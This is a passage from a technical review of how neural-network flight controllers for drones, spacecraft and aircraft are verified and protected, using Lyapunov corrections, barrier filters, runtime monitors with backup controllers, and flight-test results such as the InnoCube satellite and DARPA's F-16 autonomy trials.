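Much early work on verifying networks used ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Researchers had compressed its large table of advisories into small ReLU networks. Verifiers could then prove statements about the networks alone, for instance that a network would not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder was close ahead and approaching.

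Such a statement covers one evaluation of a network. Whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how the pilot responds, how the aircraft moves, and which advisories follow. The competition's collision-avoidance benchmark, VerticalCAS, includes all three. Every second, one of nine networks, selected by the previous advisory, issues a new climb or descent advisory. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, descending towards the intruder's altitude, and must stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds.

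When the aircraft initially descends at 22.5 feet per second, the requirement holds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but fails if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The networks are the same in both cases, so a proof about the networks alone could not have shown whether the requirement holds.

Even a good network can fail this benchmark. At 28.5 feet per second, even an immediate climb at the strongest permitted acceleration, a third of gravity, would leave the aircraft within about 97 feet of the intruder's altitude after two seconds. A failure also does not mean a collision, since the two aircraft are still 25 seconds from meeting when the test begins.

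The proofs also cover less than the requirement, which calls for safety under every sequence of permitted accelerations. The tools checked only fixed rules for choosing those accelerations. Always moving closer to the intruder may not be the worst a pilot can do, because a different choice now may lead the networks to issue a worse advisory later.

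## Building stability and protection into the controller

Proofs about a trained network often fail because the network is too large or the bounds on it are too loose. An engineer can avoid part of this problem by designing the controller so that its safety depends less on the network. The engineer can limit the network to adjusting a conventional controller that already stabilises the vehicle, or add a simpler component that corrects or replaces the network's commands before they reach the motors. The engineer then has to prove properties of the simpler component.

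### A stabilising controller with a learned addition

The simplest design adds the output of a network, a, to a conventional controller k and limits its size:

u = k(x) + a, with |a| ≤ a_max

The analysis treats the learned addition as another disturbance. If −2 tanh(x) is the trusted base controller in the one-neuron example, the limits already calculated for gusts also apply to the addition, however badly it was trained. An addition that can exceed 0.53 could tip the vehicle over, so the network has little room to improve the flight.

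Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, use a structure that permits larger additions. At each step, their controller predicts the current state from the previous state and command, using a model Ĝ of the drone. The network Q receives the difference between the measured state and the prediction:

x̂_t = Ĝ(x_{t−1}, u_{t−1})

u_t = k(x_t) + Q(x_t − x̂_t) + r_t

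where r_t is a reference command. If the model is exact, the difference equals the disturbance during the last step, such as a push from a gust. No command can change a gust that has already happened, so Q is not part of a feedback loop and cannot destabilise the drone by reacting to its own effects. Linear control theory knows this structure as the Youla parameterisation.

Q has a memory, so it must also be stable on its own. Pries and Ryll use a recurrent equilibrium network, which is contracting for every choice of its trainable parameters, so ordinary training can adjust them freely. A bounded disturbance produces a bounded output from Q, and the base controller keeps the drone's tracking error bounded.

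The proof assumes that the base controller alone makes the loop contracting, that the model is exact, that the controller has access to the full state, and that disturbances are bounded and don't depend on the state. The assumption of an exact model is the hardest to meet. If the model is wrong, the prediction error depends on the drone's commands, and Q becomes part of a feedback loop.

In the one-neuron example, suppose the controller updates every 0.1 time units and adds −q(x − x̂) to its command. A q of about 9.5 cancels a steady gust. With an exact model, the loop would be stable even with a q of 1,000. If the motor delivers 15% less than the model predicts, small tilts turn into growing oscillations once q exceeds about 57. Pries and Ryll acknowledge that model error requires a limit on how strongly Q reacts, and they cite earlier work for the proof. They give no such limit for their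 drone, although the model in its controller leaves out air drag.

### How the combined controller flies

On the simulated drone, the base controller computes a desired acceleration from the errors in position and velocity, and the network adds a correction to it. The network also receives future points of the planned path, so it can learn to slow down or cut a corner in advance. Pries and Ryll trained the network on up to 100,000 looping paths with random forces of up to 20 N. They compared the combined controller with the base controller alone and with nonlinear model predictive control.

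The table gives the root-mean-square position error. The first two rows show the range over three paths. The other rows show the average over 30 paths, excluding flights that crashed, with the crash rate in brackets.

| Condition | Base controller alone | Model predictive control | Base controller with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path within the motors' limits | 0.14 to 0.25 m | 0.18 to 0.23 m | 0.15 to 0.20 m |
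| Path beyond the motors' limits | 2.04 to 5.47 m | 0.84 to 1.77 m | 1.13 to 1.42 m |
| 50% more drag | 0.74 m (7%) | 0.73 m (0%) | 0.67 m (0%) |
| 30% slower motors | 0.49 m (0%) | 0.42 m (0%) | 0.44 m (0%) |
| 30% lower mass | 0.71 m (3%) | 0.73 m (3%) | 0.59 m (0%) |
| 30% higher mass | 0.89 m (7%) | 0.78 m (10%) | 0.62 m (0%) |
| Outside force of 10 N | 0.33 m (0%) | 0.29 m (0%) | 0.22 m (0%) |
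| Outside force of 15 N | 0.65 m (7%) | 0.71 m (27%) | 0.34 m (3%) |

The network clearly improves the base controller, especially when the path requires more thrust than the motors can produce. Model predictive control still did better on two of the three such paths, and slightly better with slow motors. The network's largest advantage is under a strong outside force, but the comparison favours it there. It trained with such forces and received a direct measure of them, the prediction error, while neither competitor, as described, estimates the disturbance. Even with no crashes in thirty flights, the true crash rate could be almost 10%.

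One of the 30 flights with the network crashed under a force of 15 N, about twice the drone's weight. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it bounds the tracking error without giving a number and assumes that the base controller remains contracting, which is doubtful once the motors reach their limits.

Even with the network, the combined controller needs only 0.58 ms per command on one processor core, compared with about 3 ms for model predictive control. In an indoor flight through strong wind, a real drone also tracked a racing path more accurately with the network than with either alternative.

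Pries and Ryll compare their design with an unconstrained network only during training. Training a network on its own to fly the drone was unstable unless the tasks became harder gradually, and even then it took longer. This suggests that a stabilising base makes training easier, but it doesn't show that the finished controller flies better than an unconstrained network.

### Adding the smallest correction that ensures convergence

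A network can also remain the main controller, with a formula that corrects its command whenever the vehicle would otherwise not converge fast enough. *Neural-Rendezvous* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2022) presents such a controller for a spacecraft that has to fly past or hit an interstellar object. These objects pass through the solar system at tens of kilometres per second, and astronomers know their orbits poorly at launch. The spacecraft must therefore revise its route as its own sensors improve the estimate. Solving the full optimisation takes about 2,000 s per step on a laptop, so a network with six hidden layers of 64 neurons imitates the solutions.

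At first the network steers alone. Once the navigation estimate is good enough, the on-board computer uses the network to calculate a desired trajectory that ends exactly at the target point, then tracks it. Let p and v be the spacecraft's position and velocity relative to the object, and p_d and v_d their desired values. The tracking error is summarised by

s = (v − v_d) + λ(p − p_d)

If s is zero, the position error shrinks at the rate λ. The Lyapunov function is V = m‖s‖², where m is the spacecraft's mass, and the controller has to satisfy

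dV/dt ≤ −2aV

for a chosen rate a. The command is u = u_d + c, where u_d is what the network commands on the desired trajectory and c is the smallest correction that satisfies this condition:

c = 0 if g ≤ 0, otherwise c = −g s/‖s‖²

g = m s · (f − f_d + λ(v − v_d) + a s)

Here f is the acceleration without thrust at the estimated state, and f_d is the same quantity on the desired trajectory. A positive g means the uncorrected command breaks the condition. The formula needs no optimisation in flight, and a whole step takes 0.8 ms.

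The one-neuron example shows how the correction works and where it fails. Let V = x² and a = 0.1, so that a positive tilt x requires u ≤ −1.1x. The network meets this condition up to a tilt of about 1.70, so the correction is zero until then. At 1.8 the network commands −1.89, but the condition requires −1.98 or lower, so the correction is −0.09. Beyond 1.82 the condition requires more than the motor's limit of 2. Tsukamoto and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can also exceed the thrusters' limits. The optimisation remains easy to solve if the limits are added to it, but there may then be no command that satisfies both the limits and the condition.

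### The bound on the miss distance

Tsukamoto and colleagues prove that, with at least a calculable probability, the expected distance by which the spacecraft misses its target point satisfies

E[miss] ≤ e^(−λT) d₀ + s₀ (e^(−λT) − e^(−aT))/(a − λ) + E_nav

apart from a small factor for the change in mass. T is the time between the start of the correction and the encounter, and d₀ and s₀ are the initial position error and the initial size of s, taken at their worst values given the navigation estimate. E_nav is the effect of navigation errors. On a long flight it approaches Ln/(maλ), where n is the level at which the navigation error settles and L measures how strongly the correction reacts to an error in the estimate.

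The bound decreases exponentially, but with the published settings part of it decreases very slowly. The rate a is 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ per second and the correction is active for 60,000 s, so e^(−aT) falls only from 1 to 0.95. An initial s₀ of 1 m/s would still add about 730 m to the bound at the encounter. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly because the spacecraft starts tracking close to its desired trajectory.

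In simulation, the spacecraft passed within 0.2 km of the target point for 99% of 100 test objects. Without the correction, the guidance network came within 1 km for 86%. The corrected controller used more propellant but stayed within the mission's allowance for every object. Tsukamoto and colleagues also added the correction to the full optimisation. Replacing that optimisation with the network increased the control effort by 5.5% and the miss distance by less than 0.01%, so the accuracy seems to come mostly from the correction.

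The miss distances depend heavily on the simulated navigation estimates, which scattered around the true state without a lasting bias. This is probably why the spacecraft missed by less than 0.2 km even though its final position estimate was uncertain by about 10 km along the direction of flight and 1 km across it. A real navigation system can be wrong in the same direction for hours, and steering cannot average out such an error. Tsukamoto and colleagues treat navigation as outside the scope of their work, but they cite separate simulations with more realistic error histories, in which their method also outperformed current practice.

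Their hardware experiments tested the computing and the actuators more than the orbital mechanics. A spacecraft simulator floating on air bearings followed 25 scaled-down trajectories in two dimensions, with artificial navigation errors, and stayed within the predicted error. The same approach guided up to 20 small drones through each other's paths to new positions. The drones used 36% more control effort than the best solution found by a central computer, which took about 75 minutes.

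### Switching to a backup controller

Runtime assurance leaves the network unchanged and adds a monitor. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual design, the Simplex architecture, in which one controller normally flies the vehicle and a verified backup controller overrides it when necessary. The backup may fly slowly or waste fuel, as long as engineers can prove that it keeps the vehicle safe starting from any state in some set B.

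The switching rule therefore lets the network stay in control only if every state the vehicle could enter before a switch takes effect is in B. If the monitor switches only after the vehicle has left B, the backup can no longer guarantee a recovery.

In the one-neuron example, the motor's command cannot exceed 2. At a tilt of 2 or more, even the full opposing command gives

dx/dt = x − 2 ≥ 0

so no controller can bring the vehicle back. The network already loses control at about 1.915, because its command at that tilt is slightly weaker than the maximum. A backup that always applies the full opposing command recovers from any tilt below 2, which makes B the set of tilts between −2 and 2. At 1.95, for instance, the network lets the vehicle drift outwards and reach 2 after about one unit of time. The backup would return it to 1.915 in about half a unit.

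The monitor has to act before the tilt reaches 2, and how early depends on what its designers assume about the network. Suppose the monitor checks the tilt every 0.1 time units and the backup takes another 0.1 to respond. If the designers can rely on the network's formula, the monitor can wait until a tilt of about 1.98, because the vehicle drifts slowly there. If they assume the network might do anything, including pushing outwards at full power, the monitor has to switch to the backup at about 1.27. The network would have recovered on its own from most of the tilts at which this more cautious monitor switches.

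This approach suits existing certification practice better than a network alone does. Engineers can write requirements for the monitor and the backup and test both as conventional software. If the monitor makes no assumptions about the network, they don't have to repeat this work after retraining the network.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command, even if a small change would have been enough. A barrier filter makes only that small change. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive or zero at safe states and negative elsewhere. The vehicle stays safe if h never falls too quickly:

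dh/dt ≥ −ω h(x)

The closer the vehicle comes to the boundary, where h = 0, the more slowly it may approach. At the boundary it may not move outwards at all. If N(x) is the network's command, the filter calculates

the permitted u that minimises ‖u − N(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −ω h(x)

For most vehicles the condition is linear in u, so the optimization is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. A function h is a valid control barrier function only if every safe state has a command within the motors' limits that satisfies the condition.

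For positive tilts in the one-neuron example, a limit of 1.95 gives h = 1.95 − x, and the filter enforces

u ≤ ω(1.95 − x) − x

At 1.95 this requires a command of −1.95, which the motor can deliver. With a limit of 2.1, the filter would have to command −2.1 at the boundary, which is more than the motor can deliver, so that barrier would be invalid.

The tilt limit of 1.95 is valid and keeps the vehicle safe by definition, but it does not ensure that the vehicle returns to upright. A vehicle that starts at 1.93 drifts out to 1.95 and stays there, because the network keeps pushing it outwards and the filter only stops it from crossing the limit. Lowering the limit to 1.9 fixes this, because the network can recover from that tilt without the filter. An engineer who wants convergence as well as safety therefore has to prove convergence separately.

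The constant ω also matters. At a tilt of 1, setting ω to 0.1 limits the tilt's growth to about 0.1 per unit of time, even though the boundary is far away. Setting ω to 10 has practically no effect until the vehicle is close to the boundary.

### Putting the limits into the output layer

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, train the network and the filter together. The barrier condition and the motors' limits form a list of linear constraints:

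A(x)u ≤ b(x)

If the network's proposed command satisfies all the constraints, the output layer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the layer calculates a set of candidate commands. Some lie on the boundary of a single constraint, and others lie where as many boundaries meet as the command has components. The layer discards every candidate that breaks a constraint and outputs the remaining one closest to the proposal. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate remains if a safe command exists. With three components and ten constraints, the layer checks 130 candidates, compared with 175 in their previous design.

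A second network replaces the fixed ω with a value that depends on the state. It can let the vehicle approach the boundary quickly in some places and slowly in others, but its effect has to fall to zero at the boundary, where the vehicle may never move outwards.

Zhao and colleagues tested the design on a simulated point that moves among three obstacles towards a goal. The cost in the table measures how much the design's commands differ from those of an unsafe controller that steers straight for the goal.

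| Controller | Cost | Share of constraint checks violated |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, ω = 0.1 | 1,095 | 0% |
| Barrier filter, ω = 10 | 379 | 0% |
| Ordinary network, penalised for violations in training | 19,000,000 | 2.7% |
| Constrained output layer, learned ω | 226 | 0% |

The penalty in training evidently isn't a substitute for a hard constraint. The output layer's advantage over a well-tuned filter is less certain, since its cost varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 95. It also reduced computing time by only about 17%. A more convincing benefit is that the network learns with the constraints in place. In one example, an ordinary network headed into a gap between obstacles, and a filter added after training acted too late to stop the point from getting stuck. The network trained with the constrained layer went around the gap.

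The guarantee holds only for states inside the safe set, and only if the engineer supplies a valid barrier function and an accurate model. The proof also allows the output to jump when the closest candidate changes, but real motors cannot follow such jumps instantly. Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that had to stay out of forbidden areas, but have not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

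### Checking a certificate during operation

As with Lyapunov functions, researchers often train a network to represent the barrier function and then have to verify it. In the satellite problem that Henzinger and colleagues studied, verification took 50 s for a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 s for one with four layers of eight neurons. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the verifier had produced no answer after two hours.

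Their alternative is to check the certificate during operation, and only around states the satellite might soon reach. At every step, the monitor uses the limits on the satellite's thrust to calculate a set containing every state it could reach within a certain time. This calculation requires no other information about the controller. If the set contains no unsafe state, no further check is needed. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point on the certificate's boundary. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions in which it is linear, so the monitor can check the barrier condition in the region around that point by solving linear inequalities. It then moves on to neighbouring regions along the boundary. If a check fails, the monitor issues a warning that can activate a backup.

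If the backup needs time H to make the vehicle safe and the monitor runs every ε seconds, the prediction has to extend 2ε + H into the future. One ε covers the calculation, and the other covers the wait for the next result. The guarantee holds only if every calculation finishes within ε.

The test problem was a satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a command every 0.1 s. The monitor looked up to 20 s ahead and took less than 16 ms per step on average. This is fast enough for practical use, but the slowest checks could still miss the deadline. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the computation grows when the satellite is near the boundary, which is where a late answer would be most dangerous.

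The verifier had shown that one 16-layer certificate was invalid. The monitor raised a warning about it in 5 of 323 simulated flights when it predicted 4 s ahead, and in 181 when it predicted 20 s ahead. A longer prediction covers more states, including many that the satellite would never reach. Such a warning correctly identifies a flaw in the certificate, but it doesn't mean the satellite was about to become unsafe.

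### The price of protection

Protection can take away a guidance and control network's ability to choose a new route, which is what made it attractive. The controllers of Pries and Ryll and of Tsukamoto and colleagues guarantee only that the vehicle stays near a reference trajectory, and the spacecraft in *Neural-Rendezvous* stops updating that trajectory when its corrected phase begins. Barrier filters need no reference trajectory, so they are easier to combine with such a network, but a cautious setting can prevent the vehicle from reaching its goal, as happened to the simulated point among the obstacles with ω = 0.1.

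The backup needs as much scrutiny as any other flight controller, because it takes over when the vehicle is close to its limits. Its proof also relies on a model. If the motor in the one-neuron example delivers only 85% of each command, the backup recovers from tilts below 1.7 instead of 2, so a monitor that switches to it at 1.98 would switch too late. Some missions also have no good backup. A drone can hover or land, but a spacecraft passing an interstellar object gets one chance, and a safe but inaccurate manoeuvre may lose the encounter.

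All of these methods depend on knowing the state. If the estimated tilt can be wrong by 0.1, the monitor that would otherwise switch at 1.98 has to switch when the estimate reaches 1.88. The true tilt may then be anywhere from 1.78 to 1.98, and the network would still have recovered from most of these tilts. Allowing for the error works only if the engineer knows how large it can be. If the network and the monitor use the same faulty sensor, the monitor's estimate may show the vehicle upright while it is falling over.

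Each unnecessary switch interrupts the flight and hands the vehicle to a less capable controller. A badly chosen rule can also make the two controllers alternate. Suppose the monitor switches to the backup at a tilt of 1.95 and returns control to the network as soon as the tilt falls below 1.95. The network pushes the vehicle outwards again, the backup pushes it back, and the vehicle never recovers. Returning control only below 1.5 prevents this. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor avoids alternation by treating the certificate as violated for the rest of the flight after one failed check. This is cautious, but a single false alarm could keep the network out of use until the next mission.

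## What flight tests have shown

The proofs and safeguards described so far all rely on a model of the vehicle. Engineers call the difference between that model and the actual vehicle the "reality gap", and they can measure it only on real hardware. Learned controllers have flown on drones and on a satellite, and the US military has let AI software fly a fighter jet. Most accounts of these flights describe simulation and testing beforehand rather than a proof of stability.

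### Drones as a stand-in for spacecraft

ESA's Advanced Concepts Team and Delft University of Technology test G&CNETs on small quadcopters, where a crash costs little. In their 2023 review, Izzo and colleagues argue that drone racing resembles spaceflight because both rely on a small on-board computer and have to make the best use of a scarce resource, which is time in a race and propellant in space. Air is harder to model than a vacuum, so drone flights are probably a harsher test of model errors than most space missions. But a drone manoeuvre lasts seconds, so it can't show how a network performs during a transfer that takes years.

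In the first flights, by Li and colleagues, the network controlled only the drone's longitudinal motion, and its commands passed through an inner-loop controller before reaching the motors. Later networks commanded the motors directly and imitated optimal solutions for a model with 16 state variables. On flights from one hover point to another, the drone dived and overshot its target. The network's commands didn't account for moments, or turning forces, that acted on the real drone but were missing from the model. The resulting errors accumulated until they destabilised the trajectory.

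The remedy was to measure the model's error in flight and give it to the network as an additional input. The drone's sensors show how its rotation is changing, and therefore what moment is acting on it. The on-board computer subtracts the moment that the model predicts:

p = measured moment − predicted moment

u = N(x, p)

The network trains on optimal solutions for different values of p, so it can output a command suited to a drone's particular error. This made a Parrot quadcopter considerably more stable in real flights and brought it closer to the optimal path. The networks that needed the current maximum motor speed received an estimate of it in the same way. Such a network, with three hidden layers of 120 neurons, ran 450 times per second on the drone's own processor. ESA's OPS-SAT satellite carried the same type of processor, so computing power shouldn't be a major obstacle in space.

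In the one-neuron example, suppose a steady push missing from the model adds 0.2 to the rate at which the tilt changes. The original controller then settles at a tilt of about 0.21 instead of zero, and it recovers only from tilts below 1.66 in the direction of the push. If the controller subtracts an exact estimate of the push from its command, the vehicle settles at zero and recovers from tilts below 1.8 in that direction. The motor's limit of 2 prevents recovery from larger tilts.

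Adaptation also creates a new way to fail. If a faulty sensor indicates a push of 0.2 that isn't there, the vehicle settles at 0.21 on the other side. The estimate takes time to compute and depends on earlier commands, so it adds another feedback path. A delay margin calculated for the network alone therefore has to be recalculated with the estimator included. The review supports the adaptive networks with flights, not with this kind of analysis.

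These networks flew fairly smooth manoeuvres that minimised energy or a mixture of energy and time. Faster flight pushes the motors to their limits and puts the drone in conditions where its behaviour is hardest to predict. Izzo and colleagues considered the reality gap the biggest obstacle to flying this aggressively.

### Racing results from 2025 and 2026

For its later racing networks, Delft dealt with the gap mainly by varying the training. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, explains in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the networks were trained by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator that modeled physics but not camera images. The simulator randomly changed the drone's properties, such as its drag and motor strength, so each network had to fly many different simulated drones with one set of weights. For most of the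 networks in *MonoRace*, nearly every property varied by at least 40%.

The team entered the networks in an Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League competition in April 2025. Each drone had to navigate with one camera and its inertial sensors. The Delft drone won the time trial, completing two laps of an indoor track with 11 gates in 16.56 s and reaching 28.23 m/s. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry, which had separate modules for planning and control and reached 12 m/s in the same event. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned controller, because the camera software also differed.

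The Delft drone also beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. The published results give no finishing times for the champions in those heats or for the drone in the final, so the time trial is better evidence of the drone's speed.

The faster networks were less reliable. A slower one that took about 23 s succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, and most of its mishaps were related to development or hardware. The network that won the time trial in about 17 s succeeded in five of seven flights. The team had also simulated each network 100 times with every property varied by up to 30%. The simulations predicted the real completion times well but not the crash rates, because the simulator left out errors in the position the drone calculates from its camera images.

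Several crashes had causes that a stability proof for the network would not normally cover. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer to its 16 g limit, and its false readings corrupted the estimate of the drone's state. Electromagnetic interference from nearby hardware spoiled between 8% and 75% of the camera images on ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes. In a race with four drones, the Delft drone flew into another because it had no way to detect it.

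To address the accelerometer problem, the team replaced the readings with accelerations from the drone model whenever the two differed too much. The winning network crashed on two of four flights without this change and on none of three with it. This is weak evidence, since a drone that crashes half the time has a one in eight chance of surviving three flights. The team also ran the corrected software on recordings of the earlier crashes, and it reconstructed the drone's path into the gate, which is more persuasive evidence.

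When sensor readings conflict with the model, this correction relies on the model, whereas the adaptive networks relied on the sensors. Each approach is reasonable for the kind of error it addresses. But a sudden real force and a false accelerometer reading may be hard for the software to distinguish, and a controller that mistakes one for the other will make the error worse.

The 2026 season showed similar weaknesses. According to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers, the team TII Racing set the fastest autonomous lap in January at 12.032 s, ahead of Delft's 12.832 s. A human pilot, MinChan Kim, then beat TII's drone in a best-of-nine final. Khaleej Times' Arabic report on the final says the score was four wins each when the drone hit a gate and could not recover. A TII researcher said that unfamiliar lighting could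 affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb the sensors and cause a loss of control. Only one drone completed the course in a race between four autonomous drones. Neither account describes how TII's drone computes its motor commands, so these crashes are evidence about autonomous racing in general more than about neural controllers.

### The LeLaR controller in orbit

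The first neural controller to turn a satellite in orbit flew on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that German universities built and launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller's design and tests. Three reaction wheels turn the satellite. When a motor speeds up a wheel, the satellite rotates the other way. Once per second, the network receives 39 numbers describing the last two states and the previous command, and outputs a torque for each wheel.

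An earlier Airbus project on the OPS-SAT satellite planned to have a network adjust a conventional controller's commands, but the network had full control only in simulation and ground tests. El Hariry, Cini and colleagues had also trained ten networks for the ArgoMoon satellite, nine of them for use after a reaction wheel had failed, as they report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025). They tested the networks on the satellite's computer connected to a simulator and planned a test in space. They considered convergence and stability extremely difficult to prove for a neural controller, so they relied on 10,000 simulated manoeuvres for each network. They credit random delays of 0.5 to 1 s during training for the successful transfer to the hardware.

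LeLaR also trained its network only in simulation, using reinforcement learning. The simulator varied the InnoCube satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% and added sensor errors 20% larger than those measured in a vacuum chamber. On 30 October 2025, the network turned InnoCube to its target attitude in 114 s and held it there. The team then trained the network further to stay within new limits on the rotation rate and tested it again in December.

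The table compares this version with the satellite's conventional controller. A manoeuvre counts as successful if the error on every axis stays below 1 degree for at least 15 s, and the settling times cover only successful manoeuvres.

| | Network in simulation | Network in orbit | Conventional controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated turn, successes | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Repeated turn, settling time | 14 to 38 s | 44 to 96 s | 66 to 74 s |
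| Varied turns, successes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Varied turns, settling time | 26 to 96 s | 52 to 124 s | 78 to 134 s |

The comparison doesn't show that neural controllers are better at pointing satellites, and Djebko and colleagues present the conventional controller as a reference rather than a competitor. InnoCube's mission required an accuracy of only 17 degrees, and nobody had tuned the conventional controller for precision. It succeeded in every manoeuvre once the researchers relaxed the tolerance to 1.8 degrees for the repeated turn and 2 degrees for the varied turns.

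The errors are also relative to the satellite's own estimate of its attitude, which came from adding up gyroscope readings. If a gyroscope has an undetected bias of 0.02 degrees per second, the estimate drifts by 1.2 degrees in a minute. The network would follow the drifting estimate, so the recorded error would stay small. The tests are therefore evidence of how well the network controlled the estimated attitude, but checking where the satellite actually pointed would require an independent sensor such as a star tracker.

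### What the simulator had missed

In orbit, the network usually took longer to settle than in simulation, at least partly because of the wheels. After being switched on, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 s, and the three wheels did not start together. At low speeds, a wheel sometimes failed to respond and then changed speed suddenly. Speed measurements could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute (rpm) without a corresponding change in attitude. The satellite's own magnetic field was also stronger than expected, and the satellite could cancel only part of the resulting disturbance.

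The simulator modelled none of the wheel faults. During a manoeuvre on 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond, but the network brought the satellite to its target once the wheel worked again. The manoeuvre took 132 s to settle. The team chose not to correct the simulator because it wanted to test whether the network could handle such differences between the simulator and the satellite without retraining.

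A wheel failure on a satellite is less dangerous than a motor failure on a drone, because a satellite without thrust or torque just keeps rotating. The one-neuron vehicle is more like the drone. If its motor stops at a tilt of 0.5, the tilt passes the recoverable limit of 1.915 after about 1.34 time units.

A monitor called the Safety Cage would switch the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or a wheel exceeded its speed limit. This is runtime assurance with an unusually simple backup, since InnoCube can tumble safely and still collect enough solar power. The operators also limited each experiment to 15 minutes. The monitor never intervened, so the flights did not test the shutdown.

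The wheel limits give some protection that is independent of the network's weights. By conservation of angular momentum, a wheel that reaches speed Ω turns a satellite that started at rest at the rate

J_wheel Ω / J_satellite

where J is the moment of inertia. With the published values and limits of 1,500 rpm for two wheels and 700 rpm for the third, the satellite can reach about 12 degrees per second around two axes and 24 around the third. No sequence of commands can therefore exceed the 20-degree limit around the first two axes, if outside torques are negligible. Around the third, the monitor is necessary.

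Before the flights, the team analysed which failures could be critical, but it did not prove that the network converges. Djebko and colleagues call for more research on formal verification to complement the Safety Cage. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) claims the test showed that AI can be used reliably in safety-critical missions. This seems too strong, because the test satellite could lose attitude control without much harm.

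### AI agents in fighter aircraft

In July 2026, an AI agent flew an F-16 fighter over Florida. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced the flight, which was part of VENOM, a programme that equips ordinary F-16s so that software can fly them. The pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and took control back for the landing. A cockpit switch changes between human and AI control.

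Earlier agents had flown the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in a dogfight. The programme manager, James Valpiani, told Aerospace America that those agents had "perfect" information and dealt with simulations instead of live sensors. The X-62A flights could therefore reveal errors in the model of the aircraft's motion, but they provided little evidence about errors in an agent's information about its surroundings. The VENOM agents must use the same sensors as other F-16s.

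It is unclear how closely these agents resemble the neural controllers analysed so far. DARPA says the equipment connects to the flight controls and leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. The agent may therefore replace the pilot while the existing flight computer still stabilises the aircraft, but the announcement doesn't specify which commands the agent issues. The agents trained through thousands of hours of simulation, but the announcement doesn't identify the learning method. DARPA has not named the contractors that developed the agents.

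The main protection in the VENOM tests is the pilot. AFMC's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, a US Air Force account, also describes ground tests and simulations from 2024 onwards, followed by flights in June 2026 to check that the modified aircraft were safe. A pilot can notice a problem that no automatic monitor was designed for, but only if it develops slowly enough and the cockpit displays are correct. These conditions were not met on the last flight of the third X-15. The military also plans to transfer the finished agents to uncrewed aircraft, which will need a different backup.

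The announcements do not report tracking errors, the number of pilot interventions or any stability analysis. They show that an agent can control an F-16 in flight and that a pilot can take over. These are useful results, but an outsider cannot tell from the announcements how close the agent came to losing control. Planned tests go from basic flying to dogfights and eventually to four aircraft against four. Each stage adds conditions, so good results at one are only partial evidence that the agent will do well at the next.

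### Using flight data in a proof

Analysis of InnoCube's simulated wheels would not have revealed a delay of 20 s, because the equations assumed that the wheels respond. Flights can reveal such errors, but they cover few conditions. LeLaR's 13 successes in the table all come from one satellite in one week, and by the earlier formula for tests without failures, they are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 21%.

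An analyst can get more out of the flights by using them to measure the disturbance that a proof has to tolerate. At each recorded moment, the model's error is

w(t) = measured rate of change of the state − f(x, u)

The proof then has to hold for every disturbance within the limits found. For instance, the earlier proof that the one-neuron vehicle stays within a tilt of 1.5 assumed gusts of at most 0.2. If flights show errors of up to 0.25, that assumption is false, but the result still holds because the controller can resist disturbances of up to 0.31 at that tilt. If the errors reach 0.35, the proof works only for tilts up to about 1.43.

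Sensor noise makes w harder to measure. If each tilt reading can be wrong by 0.01 and the readings are 0.1 time units apart, the calculated rate can be wrong by 0.2, as much as the largest gust in the original proof. Averaging over a longer time reduces this error but can hide a short, strong gust. Measuring w is even harder without an external tracking system. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a drone that flies at the level of professional pilots and whose software was tuned without data from such a system. The Delft team checked its state estimates by comparing where the gates should appear in the camera image with where they did appear. This check is useful but relies on the same camera that the drone uses to navigate.

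The next flight may produce a larger error than any measured so far. If the flights are independent and take place in the same conditions, the chance of this after n flights is 1/(n + 1), or about 2% after 43 flights. An analyst who uses the largest measured error as a limit should therefore add a margin and justify it from the physics where possible. A change in conditions can invalidate the limit altogether. During Delft's fastest lap, the measured forces and moments sometimes went outside the range that a 30% variation in the drone's properties would produce. A proof that assumed this range would not have applied at those moments, even though the drone finished the lap.

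The timing and duration of an error matter as well as its size. A wheel that ignores its commands produces an error as large as the command, and no controller can be shown to converge if such an error may last forever. Flight data can narrow the assumption, for instance to a wheel that may not respond for up to 20 s after it is switched on. The analyst can then try to prove that the satellite stays within safe limits during that time and converges afterwards.

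Errors in the estimated state need separate treatment because they enter through the network's input. The one-neuron command changes by at most twice the error in the measured tilt, so in a crude analysis an error of 0.1 counts as an extra disturbance of 0.2. Gusts of 0.2 bring the total to 0.4, which exceeds the 0.31 that the controller can resist, so the proof fails. But at a tilt of 1.5 the command has almost levelled off, and an error of 0.1 changes it by only 0.04. The total at this boundary is therefore 0.24, which is small enough to prove that the vehicle stays within 1.5.

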